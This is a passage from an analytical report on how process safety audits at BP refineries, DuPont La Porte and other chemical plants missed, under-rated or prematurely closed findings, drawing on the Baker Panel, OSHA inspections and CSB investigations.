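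The trailers differ from the other failures because they arrived after the last audit. Contractors moved into the first in November 2004, and nine more trailers followed in January and February 2005. The auditors could not have reported the trailers, but they had twice reported the weakness in management of change that allowed them. The refinery had a review procedure for placing trailers, but staff applied it only to the first. None of the reviewers knew how to do the required analysis of explosion risk, so they attached a drawing of the trailer's interior layout instead.

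The CSB calls this a "check the box" habit, a phrase it took from the Telos report, and considers it common at the refinery. Staff ticked off critical steps in the startup procedure that nobody had performed, and certified an outdated version of the procedure as current. The maintenance software let them close a job order even if nobody had done the work. Such habits are especially damaging to audits that rely on documents, because the documents can record unfinished work as done.

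BP's auditors had described most of the weak systems behind the accident, and BP had at least a year to act on each of these findings. But the auditors had not recognised that this tower could overflow, or that its relief valves discharged into a drum that could not hold the liquid.

### BP's response

BP rejected much of the CSB's report. In a statement quoted in *BP rejects US Chemical Safety Board's finding of institutionalised culture* (Pitcher, 2007), the company expressed "strong disagreement" with some of the content, particularly many of the findings and conclusions, but promised to consider the recommendations fully. It did not elaborate on its objections, according to *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007). The NZ Herald quoted the CSB as saying that BP had emphasised after the accident that following the procedures would have prevented it. This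 may well be true, since the startup procedure required the operators to drain liquid from the tower, but it does not explain why earlier startups had also gone wrong without anyone intervening.

BP wrote in its December 2005 investigation report, which the Baker Panel quotes, that its audits appeared to ignore earlier incidents and near misses and were inadequate as an early warning. BP also acknowledged that its audit process had not "flagged" how severe the problems at Texas City were.

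## What did outside reviewers find that BP's audits had missed, under-rated or wrongly closed?

BP ran five refineries in the United States, at Texas City, Texas; Carson, California; Cherry Point, Washington; Toledo, Ohio; and Whiting, Indiana. It audited all five under the same programme, usually with employees from its other sites. In August 2005, after two further serious incidents at Texas City, the CSB issued its first-ever urgent recommendation, calling on BP to set up an independent panel to examine its safety culture and oversight at all five refineries. The resulting Baker Panel compared what BP's auditors had recorded at each refinery with what outside reviewers saw there in 2006.

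### How the panel worked

BP's chief executive appointed the panel's eleven members, and BP paid for the review. The members included a former senator, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a union official who monitored refinery safety, and several process safety specialists. The panel's charter barred members from having any relationship with BP that could interfere with their judgement. BP could request factual corrections but had no control over the report. The day the report was released, the CSB said the panel had done its work in a "thorough, independent, and credible manner".

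The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people and reviewed over 340,000 pages of documents. They also surveyed the refineries' employees and contractors about process safety, and 7,451 of 10,298 responded. For the technical work, the panel hired ABSG Consulting and an independent specialist, Jack McCavit. Their teams of five or six people spent two weeks at each of four refineries between February and June 2006. At Texas City, a settlement with OSHA already required BP to pay for an outside audit, so the consultants relied partly on that audit and added their own checks. They also read BP's two previous audits of each refinery and interviewed the leader of BP's audit teams.

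The panel had no power to compel evidence, and nobody it interviewed was under oath. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior refinery managers. The panel concentrated on deficiencies that its recommendations might correct. It had no similar data on other companies, so it could not say whether BP was better or worse. It judged how effective BP's systems were, with "excellence" as the goal, and made no findings on legal compliance.

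The consultants used wider criteria than BP's auditors, who mainly checked compliance, and spent two weeks on site instead of BP's usual one. They could therefore find real weaknesses that BP's auditors had no duty to report or no time to reach. Their counts are minimums, because they only took samples and moved on to another subject once they had established a deficiency.

### Missed findings

The panel's consultants believed that several of the problems they found at Whiting and Toledo had already existed during at least one earlier BP audit that missed them. These problems involved rupture disks, occupied buildings near process units, safety shutdown systems, electrical equipment in areas where flammable vapour can collect, fired heaters, and process hazard analysis, but the consultants did not say which applied to which refinery.

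The rupture disks were the most urgent problem. Engineers sometimes place such a disk below a relief valve to protect the valve from the process fluid. The disk bursts when the pressure below it exceeds the pressure above it by a set amount, and the relief valve can then open. But if the disk has a pinhole leak, pressure builds up above it until the two sides are equal. The disk will then burst only at a much higher pressure than intended, and the vessel may fail first.

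At Whiting, the consultants read two years of quarterly log sheets for one tower. On every sheet, operators had recorded raised pressure above seven of its eight disks. The sheet's instructions were to request a repair whenever the reading was above zero, but operators had stopped doing so, apparently because they expected any repair to be short-lived. The consultants found that staff at every level, from hourly workers to managers, did not understand that the trapped pressure could disable the relief system. The refinery corrected the problem within two days of the consultants pointing it out.

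An auditor could have found this problem by reviewing documents. The log sheets the panel cites begin in April 2004, nine months after BP's most recent audit of Whiting, so the auditors could not have read them. But the refinery had repeatedly replaced failed disks between 1993 and 1998, then dropped a project to redesign the system, and completed only one work order for new disks between 2001 and 2005. BP's standards also described the hazard.

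BP alerted its other refineries, and Texas City checked its disks. When the consultants arrived in June 2006, they noticed that gauges on one piece of equipment showed raised pressure above four of its eleven disks. Operators knew about the readings but assumed the gauges were wrong. New gauges showed no pressure, which confirmed this, but nobody had checked until the consultants asked.

Some of the other subjects on the list fell outside a compliance audit. The consultants concluded that all five refineries met OSHA's requirements for studying the location of occupied buildings, yet some operating and maintenance staff had offices in old control rooms that were close to process units and not designed to withstand an explosion. A BP auditor checking only for compliance could correctly have recorded no finding. It is harder to say whether safety shutdown systems, which detect a dangerous upset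 and stop the equipment automatically, also fell outside a compliance audit. OSHA regards a 1996 industry standard for these systems as good engineering practice under the PSM standard. Ten years later, none of the five refineries had a credible plan to comply with it fully.

Cherry Point's own count of overdue inspections was misleading. BP told the panel that the count was zero at the end of every year from 2000 to 2004, and five at the end of 2005. Yet in July 2002 BP's auditors had found 207 vessels, tanks and relief valves overdue for inspection there. The refinery could have caught up by that December, but the panel questioned whether the figures were valid. In 2006 the panel's consultants found several vessels and numerous piping inspections overdue. BP's latest audit of Cherry Point was in December 2005, months before the consultants' visit, but the panel's list of BP audit findings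 on late inspections has no entry for it.

The refinery had also extended most of its relief valve test intervals to eight years in a single step, although its written procedure allowed it to double an interval at most. Its software had originally set intervals of two or three years for many valves. With the change from three years to eight, a valve last tested in 2000 would not appear on the overdue list until 2008 instead of 2003.

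In practice, staff did not wait eight years. Before each maintenance shutdown, they used their own judgement to choose which valves to test. The consultants thought these staff were very knowledgeable, but pointed out that the software would not flag a valve they left out by mistake. The consultants also found valves that had repeatedly failed their tests, yet the refinery had not shortened the interval. An auditor who compared test dates with the intervals in the software would have found almost nothing wrong. To see the problem, the auditor had to ask how the refinery had chosen the intervals.

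Whiting's records, by contrast, overstated the backlog of overdue inspections. The consultants found that about 20% of more than 250,000 points for measuring the thickness of pipe and vessel walls were overdue. BP gave the panel inconsistent figures for piping on three occasions. In December 2006 it said that the count in the refinery's maintenance database was wrong, and it also decided that many of the points were unnecessary or not critical. The refinery had gone for years without knowing the real size of its backlog.

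Incident records, which auditors also depend on, were incomplete too. From 2000 to 2005, Whiting reported an average of 507 near misses a year, while Carson, with about three-quarters as many workers, reported 36. In the panel's survey, more than half the maintenance workers at Carson, Texas City and Toledo agreed that people generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents and near misses. An auditor who checks whether a refinery investigated the incidents in its files would miss any that nobody reported.

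### Under-rated findings

BP's auditors rated a finding Priority 1 if it appeared to violate the law or BP's own standards. They rated less serious matters Priority 2, including suggestions for improving the process safety system. The panel's consultants judged that auditors at Carson, Toledo and Whiting had rated several Priority 1 matters as Priority 2.

The rating determined who heard about a problem. BP reported the status of open Priority 1 items to the leaders of its worldwide refining business and generally expected refineries to close them before the next audit. Each refinery managed its Priority 2 items alone. If auditors rated a violation as Priority 2, the refinery's managers still received it, but it looked optional and nobody above them was likely to ask about it.

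The consultants mentioned "several" findings but did not list them, so readers cannot tell how common the errors were. The consultants' own ratings also depended on judgement. BP's definitions left room for disagreement because they described a Priority 1 finding both as a compliance gap and as something critical to the refinery's performance targets. The panel thought the errors might mean that some auditors lacked competence, experience or independence. It recommended that BP improve the rating system so that auditors applied it consistently.

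### Findings that came back

BP's auditors were much better at reporting overdue inspections than the refineries were at preventing them. The table shows what the auditors reported in two successive audits of each refinery and what outside reviewers found in 2006.

| Refinery | Earlier BP audit | Later BP audit | Outside reviewers, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carson | 2002: 62 pressure vessels, 650 relief valves | 2005: 166 pressure vessels, 134 relief valves | 29 pressure vessels, 29 relief valves, 22 piping systems |
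| Cherry Point | 2002: 81 vessels, 37 tanks, 89 relief valves | 2005: no finding listed | Several vessels, numerous piping inspections |
| Texas City | 2001: "a large number" of inspections | 2004: several types of equipment, no numbers | 384 items in six units |
| Toledo | 2001: 44 relief valves | 2004: 54 relief valves, 77 personnel protection monitors | At least one late vibration check on nearly all rotating equipment |
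| Whiting | 2001: more than 10% of relief valves | 2003: 100 relief valves, 534 alarm components | 20 relief valves, about half of small pumps late for vibration checks |

The outside reviewers' numbers come from samples, so the lower figures for Carson do not prove that the refinery had improved. The panel also acknowledged that the overdue items may be a small share of the total, since a refinery can have thousands of relief valves. It still considered any overdue safety-critical equipment a concern, because one neglected valve can cause a disaster.

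At Carson, the number of relief valves overdue for inspection fell by about four-fifths between the two audits, but the number of overdue vessels more than doubled. The auditors rated both problems Priority 1 each time, in almost the same words. They also reported far more overdue inspections than the company's own tally, which showed 45 for vessels and 36 for relief valves at the end of 2005. The refinery may have cleared much of the backlog in the weeks after the audit, or the two counts may have used different rules.

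Carson was also slow to act on its hazard analyses. In 2002 it had more than 60 open actions that were over three years old. In 2005 it had around 200 open actions, some more than eight years old, but only three were overdue. An old action isn't overdue if its due date was set far ahead or postponed, so a manager who looked only at the number of overdue actions would have thought Carson was doing well.

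The same problem existed higher up in the company. In 2004 BP's internal auditors criticised how its refining and marketing business closed actions, and the managers in charge promised to clear the overdue ones by April 1, 2005. In mid-2005, about 760 of the refining business's 2,378 open actions (almost 32%) were past their target dates. These figures cover more than compliance audits, and the panel did not say how many of the actions belonged to the US refineries.

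The panel thought that when an audit found overdue inspections, BP's refineries often made a concerted effort to complete them but did not correct what had caused the delays, so the backlog grew again before the next audit. John Browne, BP's chief executive, accepted that some audits had identified the same issues repeatedly, and told the panel that "there was a stubbornness around getting things done".

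BP's internal auditors found a similar pattern in its wider health and safety audits. For three years in a row, they criticised the company for failing to track and close actions. In August 2005 they reported that managers were not engaged in closing actions because there appeared to be "little consequence" for leaving them open. They warned that sites had begun to question why they should put effort into audits if nobody seemed to care what happened afterwards.

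### Findings closed too early

The Cherry Point refinery had marked every recommendation from its previous audit as complete by July 2002, but BP's auditors had to repeat two of them, one about hazard analysis documents and the other about approving contractors.

They found clearer examples in December 2005. The refinery had not tested the fire water systems in two process units. Auditors had raised this in 2002, and the 2005 auditors wrote that the refinery had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance". The refinery had closed two other findings from 2002, on further fire water tests and on checks of the seals that keep valves in position, after its inspection department said it would do the work. The 2005 auditors found no records that anyone had done it.

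BP's own employees caught these cases, so internal auditors could recognise a false closure and report it bluntly, but they did so three years late. The refinery decided when an action was complete, and nobody independent of it checked until the next audit. In the meantime, managers could have believed that the fire water systems had passed their tests.

The panel's consultants found that Carson similarly closed audit actions once staff had written a plan, without waiting for them to carry it out. Such closures also make backlog figures hard to interpret. The consultants credited Cherry Point with reducing its backlog of actions to zero in 2005 through "an intense focus", but only a check of the equipment or test records can show whether staff finished the work or just closed the entries.

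### Why the audits fell short

The panel criticised the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their audits, the reliance on BP employees, and how few people reviewed the results.

BP required its auditors to have at least ten years' experience, but none of it had to be in auditing. It gave them no formal training in how to audit, although most teams had at least one member who had audited before. An internal BP review of its health and safety audits also found that the refining business had sometimes assigned people to an audit only a week before it began.

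The panel doubted that BP's audit teams were large enough to examine a refinery thoroughly in one working week, part of which they spent in opening and closing meetings. It accepted that such an audit might satisfy the PSM standard, but thought BP had used the audits mainly to confirm that the required systems existed and had not asked whether they made the refinery safer.

This criticism is hard to reconcile with the panel's own estimate that BP's auditors spent most of their time in the field, and the panel did not explain the discrepancy. The estimate is for audits at all five refineries, while BP's investigation, which found too much attention to documents, covered only Texas City. The auditors also spent much of their time in the field talking to refinery staff, who may describe a procedure correctly even if they don't always follow it.

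Almost all the auditors were BP employees from outside the refinery they were auditing. The panel saw some benefit in this, because the auditors could carry good ideas from one site to another. But it thought they tended to share a view of "how things are done at BP" and had little to compare it with. John Manzoni, the head of BP's refining and marketing business, agreed that outside audits gave a different level of assurance.

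The panel offered these criticisms as explanations but did not test them separately. Its consultants came from outside BP, had twice as long as BP's auditors and used wider criteria, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. None of the first three criticisms explains why the same overdue inspections kept appearing, because BP's auditors had reported those correctly.

The panel's remaining criticism was about who saw the results, and it fits the repeat findings better. The final audit report went to the refinery's manager, its safety staff and a committee there. BP gave little guidance on what should happen next. The vice-president responsible for health, safety and technology in refining did not receive the audit reports for the five US refineries, even though part of the vice-president's department coordinated the audits.

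The panel gathered that Manzoni heard either that a site complied or that it had some problems to deal with. A few times a year, he received a summary of findings or discussed audits with the internal audit department. BP did not read its old compliance audits of the five refineries together to look for common problems until 2006. In every year from 2000 to 2005, at least one refinery's audit had found overdue inspections, a pattern that an earlier review would have revealed.

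Executives had other sources, but these were also too general. Each refinery manager wrote an annual safety report, which BP combined with reports from other refineries and then from other businesses. The Department of Energy (2007) pointed out this loss of refinery-specific data in a safety advisory to its own sites and contractors. BP's head office had told a committee of the board that, from 2003, it would monitor overdue inspections and leaks. According to the panel, later reports to that committee did not discuss BP's performance on either measure. They continued to include injury rates, which were mostly improving.

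The panel found that executives either did not receive information suggesting deficiencies at particular refineries or did not respond to it effectively. It saw no sign that anyone had acted in bad faith.

### Two citations over audit findings

Inspectors also accused BP of failing to act on its own audits. OSHA inspected the Toledo refinery in October 2005 and issued a citation in April 2006. OSHA alleged that the refinery did not respond promptly to audit findings or document that it had corrected the deficiencies, both of which paragraph (o) requires. It made similar allegations about recommendations from hazard analyses and incident investigations. It also alleged that the refinery had been slow to repair or replace some monitors that BP knew were faulty. BP contested the citation in May 2006.

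In November 2006 Indiana OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, cited the Whiting refinery. It alleged that the refinery had not addressed three findings from its 2003 audit, although the refinery's tracking data showed them as addressed. If the allegation was correct, this was another case of premature closure. The agency also alleged that inspections were late in four areas of the refinery and that several rupture disks or their gauges were faulty. The refinery had investigated its rupture disks weeks earlier.

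Both citations are allegations, and the panel did not investigate the facts behind the rupture disk charges. It noted, however, that the problems alleged at Toledo resembled those in BP's 2004 audit there, and that its consultants had seen similar problems at both refineries. When the inspectors arrived, managers already had audit reports from their own refineries describing many of these weaknesses.

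### BP's new audits

BP began to redesign its audits while the panel was still at work. It moved responsibility for them from the refining and marketing business to a new safety and operations department, whose audit group would be independent of refinery managers. BP planned to hire roughly half the auditors from outside the company and have all of them trained externally.

Each large site would still have an audit every three years, but the fieldwork would last ten days, after three or four days of preparation. The auditors would first check whether a site had the right systems, and then take "deep" samples to see whether people followed them. They would agree on a deadline for each action with the refinery manager and share the deadlines with more senior managers. The audit group would verify that the refinery had completed each action, and report late ones as far up as the chief executive.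 BP's internal audit department would review the whole process once a year.

Most of this answered the panel's criticisms directly, but auditors BP hired from elsewhere would still be BP employees. The panel recommended that BP also periodically use outside audit teams at each refinery. It wanted executives to be told when a refinery missed the deadline for an action, and told again if it missed a renegotiated deadline. Otherwise, a refinery could keep an action off the overdue list by postponing the deadline.

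BP was still setting up the new system when the panel reported in January 2007, so the report contains no results from it. Some backlogs had already shrunk. At Texas City, BP counted 1,788 overdue inspections at the end of 2004 and 319 in July 2006, 210 of them for equipment no longer in service. But outside reviewers that year found 384 overdue items in six of the refinery's units. They included pumps and instruments, which BP did not, so both figures may be correct.

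The panel expected the changes, if carried out and sustained, to "greatly enhance" BP's audits. To avoid relying on BP's word, it recommended that the board hire an independent monitor for at least five years to report publicly each year on the company's progress.

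## What did inspectors and accident investigators find at other companies?

After the Texas City explosion, OSHA set out to inspect nearly every eligible US refinery, with help from the states that enforce workplace safety themselves. The programme began in June 2007, and OSHA finished the last inspections in 2011. A refinery that had followed the PSM standard since 1992 would have completed about four compliance audits before the programme began. If those audits had worked well and managers had acted on them, inspectors should have found little to cite.

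The fullest figures on what inspectors found are in *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs* (Marshall, 2012), a talk that OSHA's PSM coordinator gave at a union safety conference. Each refinery inspection took about 1,000 hours, 40 times the OSHA average. The inspections resulted in an average of 11.2 citations each, compared with 2.3 for OSHA's earlier inspections under the standard.

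In July 2009 OSHA began a pilot programme of inspections at the other sites that the standard covers, including chemical plants and ammonia refrigeration plants. These inspections were shorter and covered only selected units. By November 2011, 173 of them had led to citations, and 891 of the alleged violations were of the PSM standard. The table breaks down the PSM citations by element of the standard.

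| Element | Refinery citations | Share at refineries | Share at chemical and other plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical integrity | 198 | 19.5% | 23.2% |
| Process safety information | 177 | 17.4% | 20.9% |
| Operating procedures | 174 | 17.1% | 14.0% |
| Process hazard analysis | 168 | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| Management of change | 92 | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Incident investigation | 68 | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Contractors | 44 | 4.3% | 3.4% |
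| Compliance audits | 41 | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Training | 29 | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Emergency planning | 14 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Employee participation | 12 | 1.2% | 2.8% |

The averages per inspection are less reliable than they look. The figure for chemical plants, 8.4, excludes inspections that ended without a citation, and the refinery figure may too. Dittrick's *ASSE* (2009), a news report on an OSHA presentation, gives 681 violations from 165 refinery programme inspections, or about four each, alongside an official average of 11.5. OSHA also inspected contractors under the programme, which affects the average. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* gives 348 citations under the PSM standard at the first 14 refineries, or about 25 each.

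### What the counts show about audits

Few of the citations were for compliance audits, but the refineries may still have audited themselves poorly. A refinery can meet every requirement of paragraph (o) even if its auditors miss overdue inspections and inaccurate drawings.

A mechanical integrity citation also doesn't show whether an audit missed the fault. If an inspector cites a refinery for a relief valve that is overdue for inspection, the auditors may never have checked that valve, or they may have reported it to managers who did nothing. The valve may also have become overdue after the audit, which could have taken place almost three years earlier.

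The counts also depend on what inspectors checked. They worked from lists of questions, and Marshall acknowledged that the citations reflected the programme's focus on process safety information, incident investigation and compliance with engineering codes. Employers can contest citations, so the totals count alleged violations. Legal limits on citing old audit findings may also have reduced the number of audit citations.

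To find out what the audits had missed, someone would have to compare each refinery's last audit report with the inspectors' citations, item by item. OSHA's published summaries don't include this comparison. The Baker Panel came closest, at BP's Toledo refinery, but it noted only a general resemblance.

The inspections provide better evidence about what companies did after an audit. Marshall's examples of audit citations all concern the duty to respond to findings and correct them. Two successive audits at one company had reported problems with pre-startup safety reviews and management of change, and the employer had not resolved them. Other employers had not addressed findings about control room ventilation or test intervals.

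OSHA concluded in one talk that refineries were not resolving findings from audits and hazard analyses "at a rate expected of large, sophisticated employers". Barab (2012), a senior OSHA official, repeated the remark four months later in a talk also called *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*. The remark is a judgement by officials who knew the inspection results. Neither talk gives the actual rate or the rate OSHA expected, so readers can't estimate from it what share of findings stayed open.

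The citations for hazard analysis support that judgement. Inspectors cited refineries 52 times for not addressing the recommendations of their own hazard analyses, more than all the citations under paragraph (o) combined. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2017), which summarises the lessons of the programme, adds that many of these recommendations were more than five years old. If a refinery audited on schedule, a recommendation that old had been open during at least one compliance audit. In one of Marshall's examples, 23 findings from a 1996 analysis were still unresolved after at least three audits should have taken place. OSHA's accounts don't show whether the auditors overlooked these recommendations or reported them without effect.

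Cost explains only some of the delay, since many of the open recommendations would have required little investment, according to Marshall. One employer had periodically commissioned new studies of whether its control rooms could withstand an explosion but had not resolved the recommendations from earlier studies.

At chemical and refrigeration plants, by contrast, about two-thirds of the audit citations concerned whether the employer had carried out and certified a proper audit. The clause that requires employers to evaluate their compliance and certify that they have done so accounted for 3.0% of PSM citations, and the whole audit element for 4.5%. Ammonia refrigeration plants made up about 40% of these inspections, and some of them may have had few staff who knew the standard. Where an employer had not audited at all, the failure was not that an audit had missed a finding, underrated it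 or closed it too early.

### How DuPont closed a finding about ventilation

DuPont ran the insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, mentioned earlier, where external auditors accepted the gas detectors in 2007 and a release of methyl mercaptan killed four workers in November 2014. DuPont had long experience of process safety and sold its management system to other companies. The CSB's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019) describes several kinds of audit at the site, including one that found a relevant problem five years before the accident.

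The release followed a cold-weather shutdown during which water got into the pipe that fed methyl mercaptan to the process and formed an ice-like solid, blocking the pipe. On November 14 engineers asked operators to warm the pipe with hot water, and operators opened valves into a waste gas pipe to give the expanding liquid somewhere to go. When the blockage cleared early the next morning, liquid methyl mercaptan flowed into the waste gas pipe and raised the pressure there. Workers were used to high pressure in that pipe and normally relieved it by draining liquid inside the building. This time they drained highly toxic methyl mercaptan, and about 24,000 pounds escaped.

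In 2009 DuPont's auditors found no record that anyone had tested whether the building's ventilation could distribute fresh air effectively, and they recommended regular tests. The plant set its maintenance software to issue work orders for the tests and closed the action item in March 2010. The first test was due that November but did not happen until 2012, partly because no specific person was responsible for it. Staff then measured the airflow on one side of the building but did not analyse the results or decide what level was acceptable. They never measured it on the other side, where the release later occurred.

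The auditors had described the deficiency correctly and recommended a sensible remedy, but the plant closed the action prematurely, counting it as complete once it had a plan. The plant measured performance by how long it took to close an action, so closing one early improved the figures. The CSB found other actions that staff had closed by sending an email, without checking whether anyone had carried them out.

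Proper tests might not have saved the four workers. On the night of the release, neither of the building's rooftop fans was working, despite an "urgent" work order from nearly a month earlier. The CSB thought even working fans would probably not have prevented a lethal atmosphere, because so much gas escaped. Engineers had designed the ventilation to prevent explosions by keeping flammable gas below a quarter of the concentration at which it can ignite. For methyl mercaptan, a quarter of that concentration is 65 times the level considered immediately dangerous to life or health.

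The CSB argued that effective testing should have led the plant to consider other safeguards, such as more gas detectors or breathing equipment. This is plausible, but it depends on how managers would have responded to the results. The plant's emergency procedures already called for restricting access to the building when a fan was out of service, but staff came and went as usual.

### What DuPont's other audits missed

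The plant also ran its own PSM compliance audits, spread over a three-year cycle. Between 2012 and 2014 these took 68 auditor-days, or about 540 hours at eight hours a day. OSHA spent nearly twice as long on an average refinery inspection, although its total may include preparation and paperwork. According to the CSB, DuPont's audits "did not identify or effectively correct" long-standing deficiencies in areas such as hazard analysis and management of change. The CSB does not say which deficiencies the audits missed and which they found but did not effectively correct.

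Auditors had a reasonable chance of finding at least one of these deficiencies. In 2011 the plant installed a new incinerator for its waste gas, and liquid kept collecting in the pipes that led to it. Managers gave operators daily instructions to drain the liquid inside the building, but nobody wrote a procedure or reviewed the change for safety. In any of the next three years, an auditor could have learned of the practice by reading those instructions or asking an operator what he did when the pressure rose.

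An auditor would have found the hazard analysis harder to fault. In 2011 a team considered more than a hundred scenarios, including a blockage of this kind, which it gave the lowest possible risk rating. The team noted that heating the pipe would clear the blockage but did not consider what could go wrong while somebody heated it. The plant's rules required no further safeguards for a scenario rated this low, so an auditor would have seen a completed analysis that identified the hazard and left no action open. To object, the auditor would have had to challenge the team's engineering judgement.

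DuPont repeated the analyses after the accident with a more thorough method. Employees told the CSB that the new approach was producing hundreds of actions to control hazards nobody had identified before.

The engineers made the decisions of November 14 the day before the release, so no audit could have reported them. They did not do the safety review that management of change requires, either for the hot water or for the open valves. At most, an earlier audit could have warned that plant staff tended to skip such reviews.

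DuPont also had audits under Responsible Care, a safety programme that the chemical industry's trade association, the American Chemistry Council, requires of its members. In one of these, the 2007 audit that accepted the gas detectors, two outside auditors spent six days at a site with about 800 employees and contractors. The detectors sounded an alarm at 25 parts per million, although OSHA's exposure limit was 10 and the federal research institute for workplace safety recommended 0.5. The auditors could have found the problem by comparing the alarm setting with either limit.

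A check against company policy would not have helped, because DuPont's own standard for highly toxic materials allowed alarm settings above OSHA's limit. The plant audited itself under Responsible Care six more times before the accident. The CSB reports that none of these audits identified or effectively corrected the site's serious deficiencies.

The trade association had once relied entirely on such self-audits. After a 2002 explosion at First Chemical's plant in Pascagoula, Mississippi, the CSB found significant differences between the company's self-audit report and the actual state of the plant before the explosion. The association responded by requiring third-party audits. The La Porte report gives no examples of these differences, so they could have been deficiencies that First Chemical missed or ones it wrongly marked as corrected.

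Of DuPont's audits at La Porte, those under EPA's accident-prevention rule were the weakest. The CSB called them superficial because the auditors focused on the summary the plant had sent to EPA instead of the substance of the rule. EPA first inspected the site under that rule after the accident, and alleged 22 violations, including missing operating procedures and poor management of change. DuPont settled for $3.1 million without admitting liability.

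OSHA had inspected the site once in the previous ten years, after a different release. After the accident, it alleged 11 violations related to the release and eight more in other parts of the site. Many of the allegations concerned subjects that DuPont's auditors were supposed to cover, such as hazard analysis and operating procedures. The CSB's account doesn't match the alleged violations with individual audit findings, so it doesn't show how many the auditors had already reported.

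### When the engineering review is wrong

Compliance auditors usually have to trust specialists about corrosion, as they do about relief valve sizes. A heat exchanger ruptured at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, on April 2, 2010, and the fire killed seven workers. The CSB's *Tesoro Anacortes Refinery Investigation Report* (2014) found that hot, high-pressure hydrogen had weakened the steel by forming cracks inside it. Such cracks can be microscopic and very hard to detect.

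The refinery's corrosion reviews had not identified this type of damage as a credible danger for the exchanger. The specialists relied mainly on the original design temperatures instead of measuring the actual ones. They compared the design conditions with an industry chart of the combinations of temperature and hydrogen pressure at which steel should be safe. But the CSB estimated that the part that ruptured had operated within the chart's safe range, and concluded that the chart was inaccurate.

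The CSB's findings concern engineering reviews, so they do not establish what Tesoro's compliance auditors reported. But they illustrate how much an audit depends on sound technical standards. An auditor who found complete corrosion reviews on file, based on the accepted industry chart, would probably have had no reason to record a deficiency.

Other warnings at Anacortes took no knowledge of metallurgy to recognize. The exchangers often leaked flammable liquid during startup and sometimes caught fire, and managers did not always investigate the cause. The startup procedure called for one outside operator, but supervisors frequently brought in extra people to deal with leaks and stiff valves. On the day of the accident, a supervisor had asked for five extra people. Auditors could have noticed this practice by comparing the procedure with what operators said they did.

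In 2019, explosions and a fire destroyed much of TPC Group's butadiene plant in Port Neches, Texas, after a solid polymer had built up in piping connected to out-of-service equipment. According to a CSB safety video quoted by 12NewsNow, TPC could have prevented the build-up by following a 2016 recommendation to flush such piping regularly. The CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) lists the implementation of actions from hazard analyses among the safety issues and puts the on-site damage at $450 million. The failure to follow the recommendation resembles an uncorrected audit finding, but neither source indicates that the recommendation came from a compliance audit.

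### The plants that investigators don't visit

The CSB investigates plants that have had accidents. If auditors find a fault and the company repairs it, there may be no accident and no CSB report. CSB reports can therefore show how audits fail, but not how often they fail.

Suppose auditors at 100 plants report that nobody has tested the ventilation. Ninety-five plants test and repair it, and five mark the finding closed without doing the work. If one of those five later has a fatal release, the CSB will investigate, and its files will contain one audit finding about ventilation and one failure to correct it, even though the audits led to repairs at 95 plants. The files would look the same if 60 plants had closed the finding without doing the work and only one of them had later had a fatal release.

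Knowing the outcome also affects how investigators judge earlier decisions. The CSB acknowledged in its La Porte investigation that after a major accident, it is common to see how a hazard analysis team could have recommended more or better safeguards, but the team has to decide in advance what is good enough. DuPont's team had over a hundred scenarios to consider and did not know, as the investigators did, which one would kill people.

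One way to allow for hindsight is to ask what a competent person could have recognised without knowing about the accident. By this test, the ventilation case at La Porte is strong evidence, because DuPont's auditors wrote the finding down five years earlier and the missing tests were documented. The instructions to drain liquid inside the building are also fairly strong evidence, because operators received them every day. The damaged steel at Anacortes is much weaker evidence against anyone who reviewed the refinery's records, because the industry's chart was wrong.

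OSHA's refinery programme avoids part of the selection problem. Before 2007, accidents, complaints and referrals had prompted 73% of OSHA's inspections under the PSM standard, but Marshall says that OSHA planned almost all of the refinery inspections in advance, so inspectors found unresolved recommendations at refineries that OSHA had not selected in response to a recent accident. The chemical plant figures are less representative, since 38% of those inspections were unplanned. OSHA alleged eight violations at La Porte in units that had not been involved in the release.

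Even the refinery programme did not cover a random sample of industry. OSHA chose refining because it had more fatal or catastrophic releases of hazardous chemicals than any other sector under the standard. Refineries in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems, were exempt from planned inspections. Both choices probably made the results look worse than they would across all plants covered by the standard.

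The inspections and accident reports cannot show how much a poor audit raises the risk of an accident. To measure that, researchers would need audit reports and correction records from similar plants with and without accidents, and employers do not have to publish these records.

The CSB has long campaigned for stronger process safety rules, and it argues in the La Porte report that companies can satisfy the present ones by "checking the box". Readers who disagree may discount that conclusion, but the CSB's opinion of the rules does not affect the dates on which DuPont closed the ventilation action and first tested the airflow.

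### The CSB's position in late 2026

Much of the public evidence about how audits relate to accidents comes from the CSB, an agency that the White House wants to close. It has fewer than 50 employees and a budget of about $14 million, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters* (2026). Congress approved that amount for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, as the American Society of Safety Professionals reported in *CSB Secures Full FY26 Funding* (2026).

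President Trump proposed eliminating the CSB's funding for the following year, according to the agency's *Budget Request FY 2027*. It was the sixth such attempt since 2017, according to Safety+Health, and Congress had rejected all the earlier ones. A House subcommittee approved about $8.2 million, a cut of more than 41%. In June 2026 a House committee restored the figure to $14 million, according to KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026). The full House, the Senate and the president still had to approve the money.

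The White House argues that the CSB duplicates the work of EPA and OSHA. Barab, who has since left OSHA, told WTOP News that those agencies mainly determine whether a company broke existing rules, while the CSB looks for the root causes of an accident, including ones that no rule covers. The La Porte case supports this distinction, since OSHA and EPA alleged violations there and the CSB traced how the plant had closed an audit action without doing the work.

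The CSB was conducting major investigations while Congress debated its budget. It opened an inquiry within a day of a May 2026 tank rupture that killed 11 people at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, according to Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board*. A former board member warned that a cut of about 40% would probably force the agency to reduce its staff. Longview's representative in Congress said three board seats were vacant, according to Common Dreams' *'Profits Over Safety'*.

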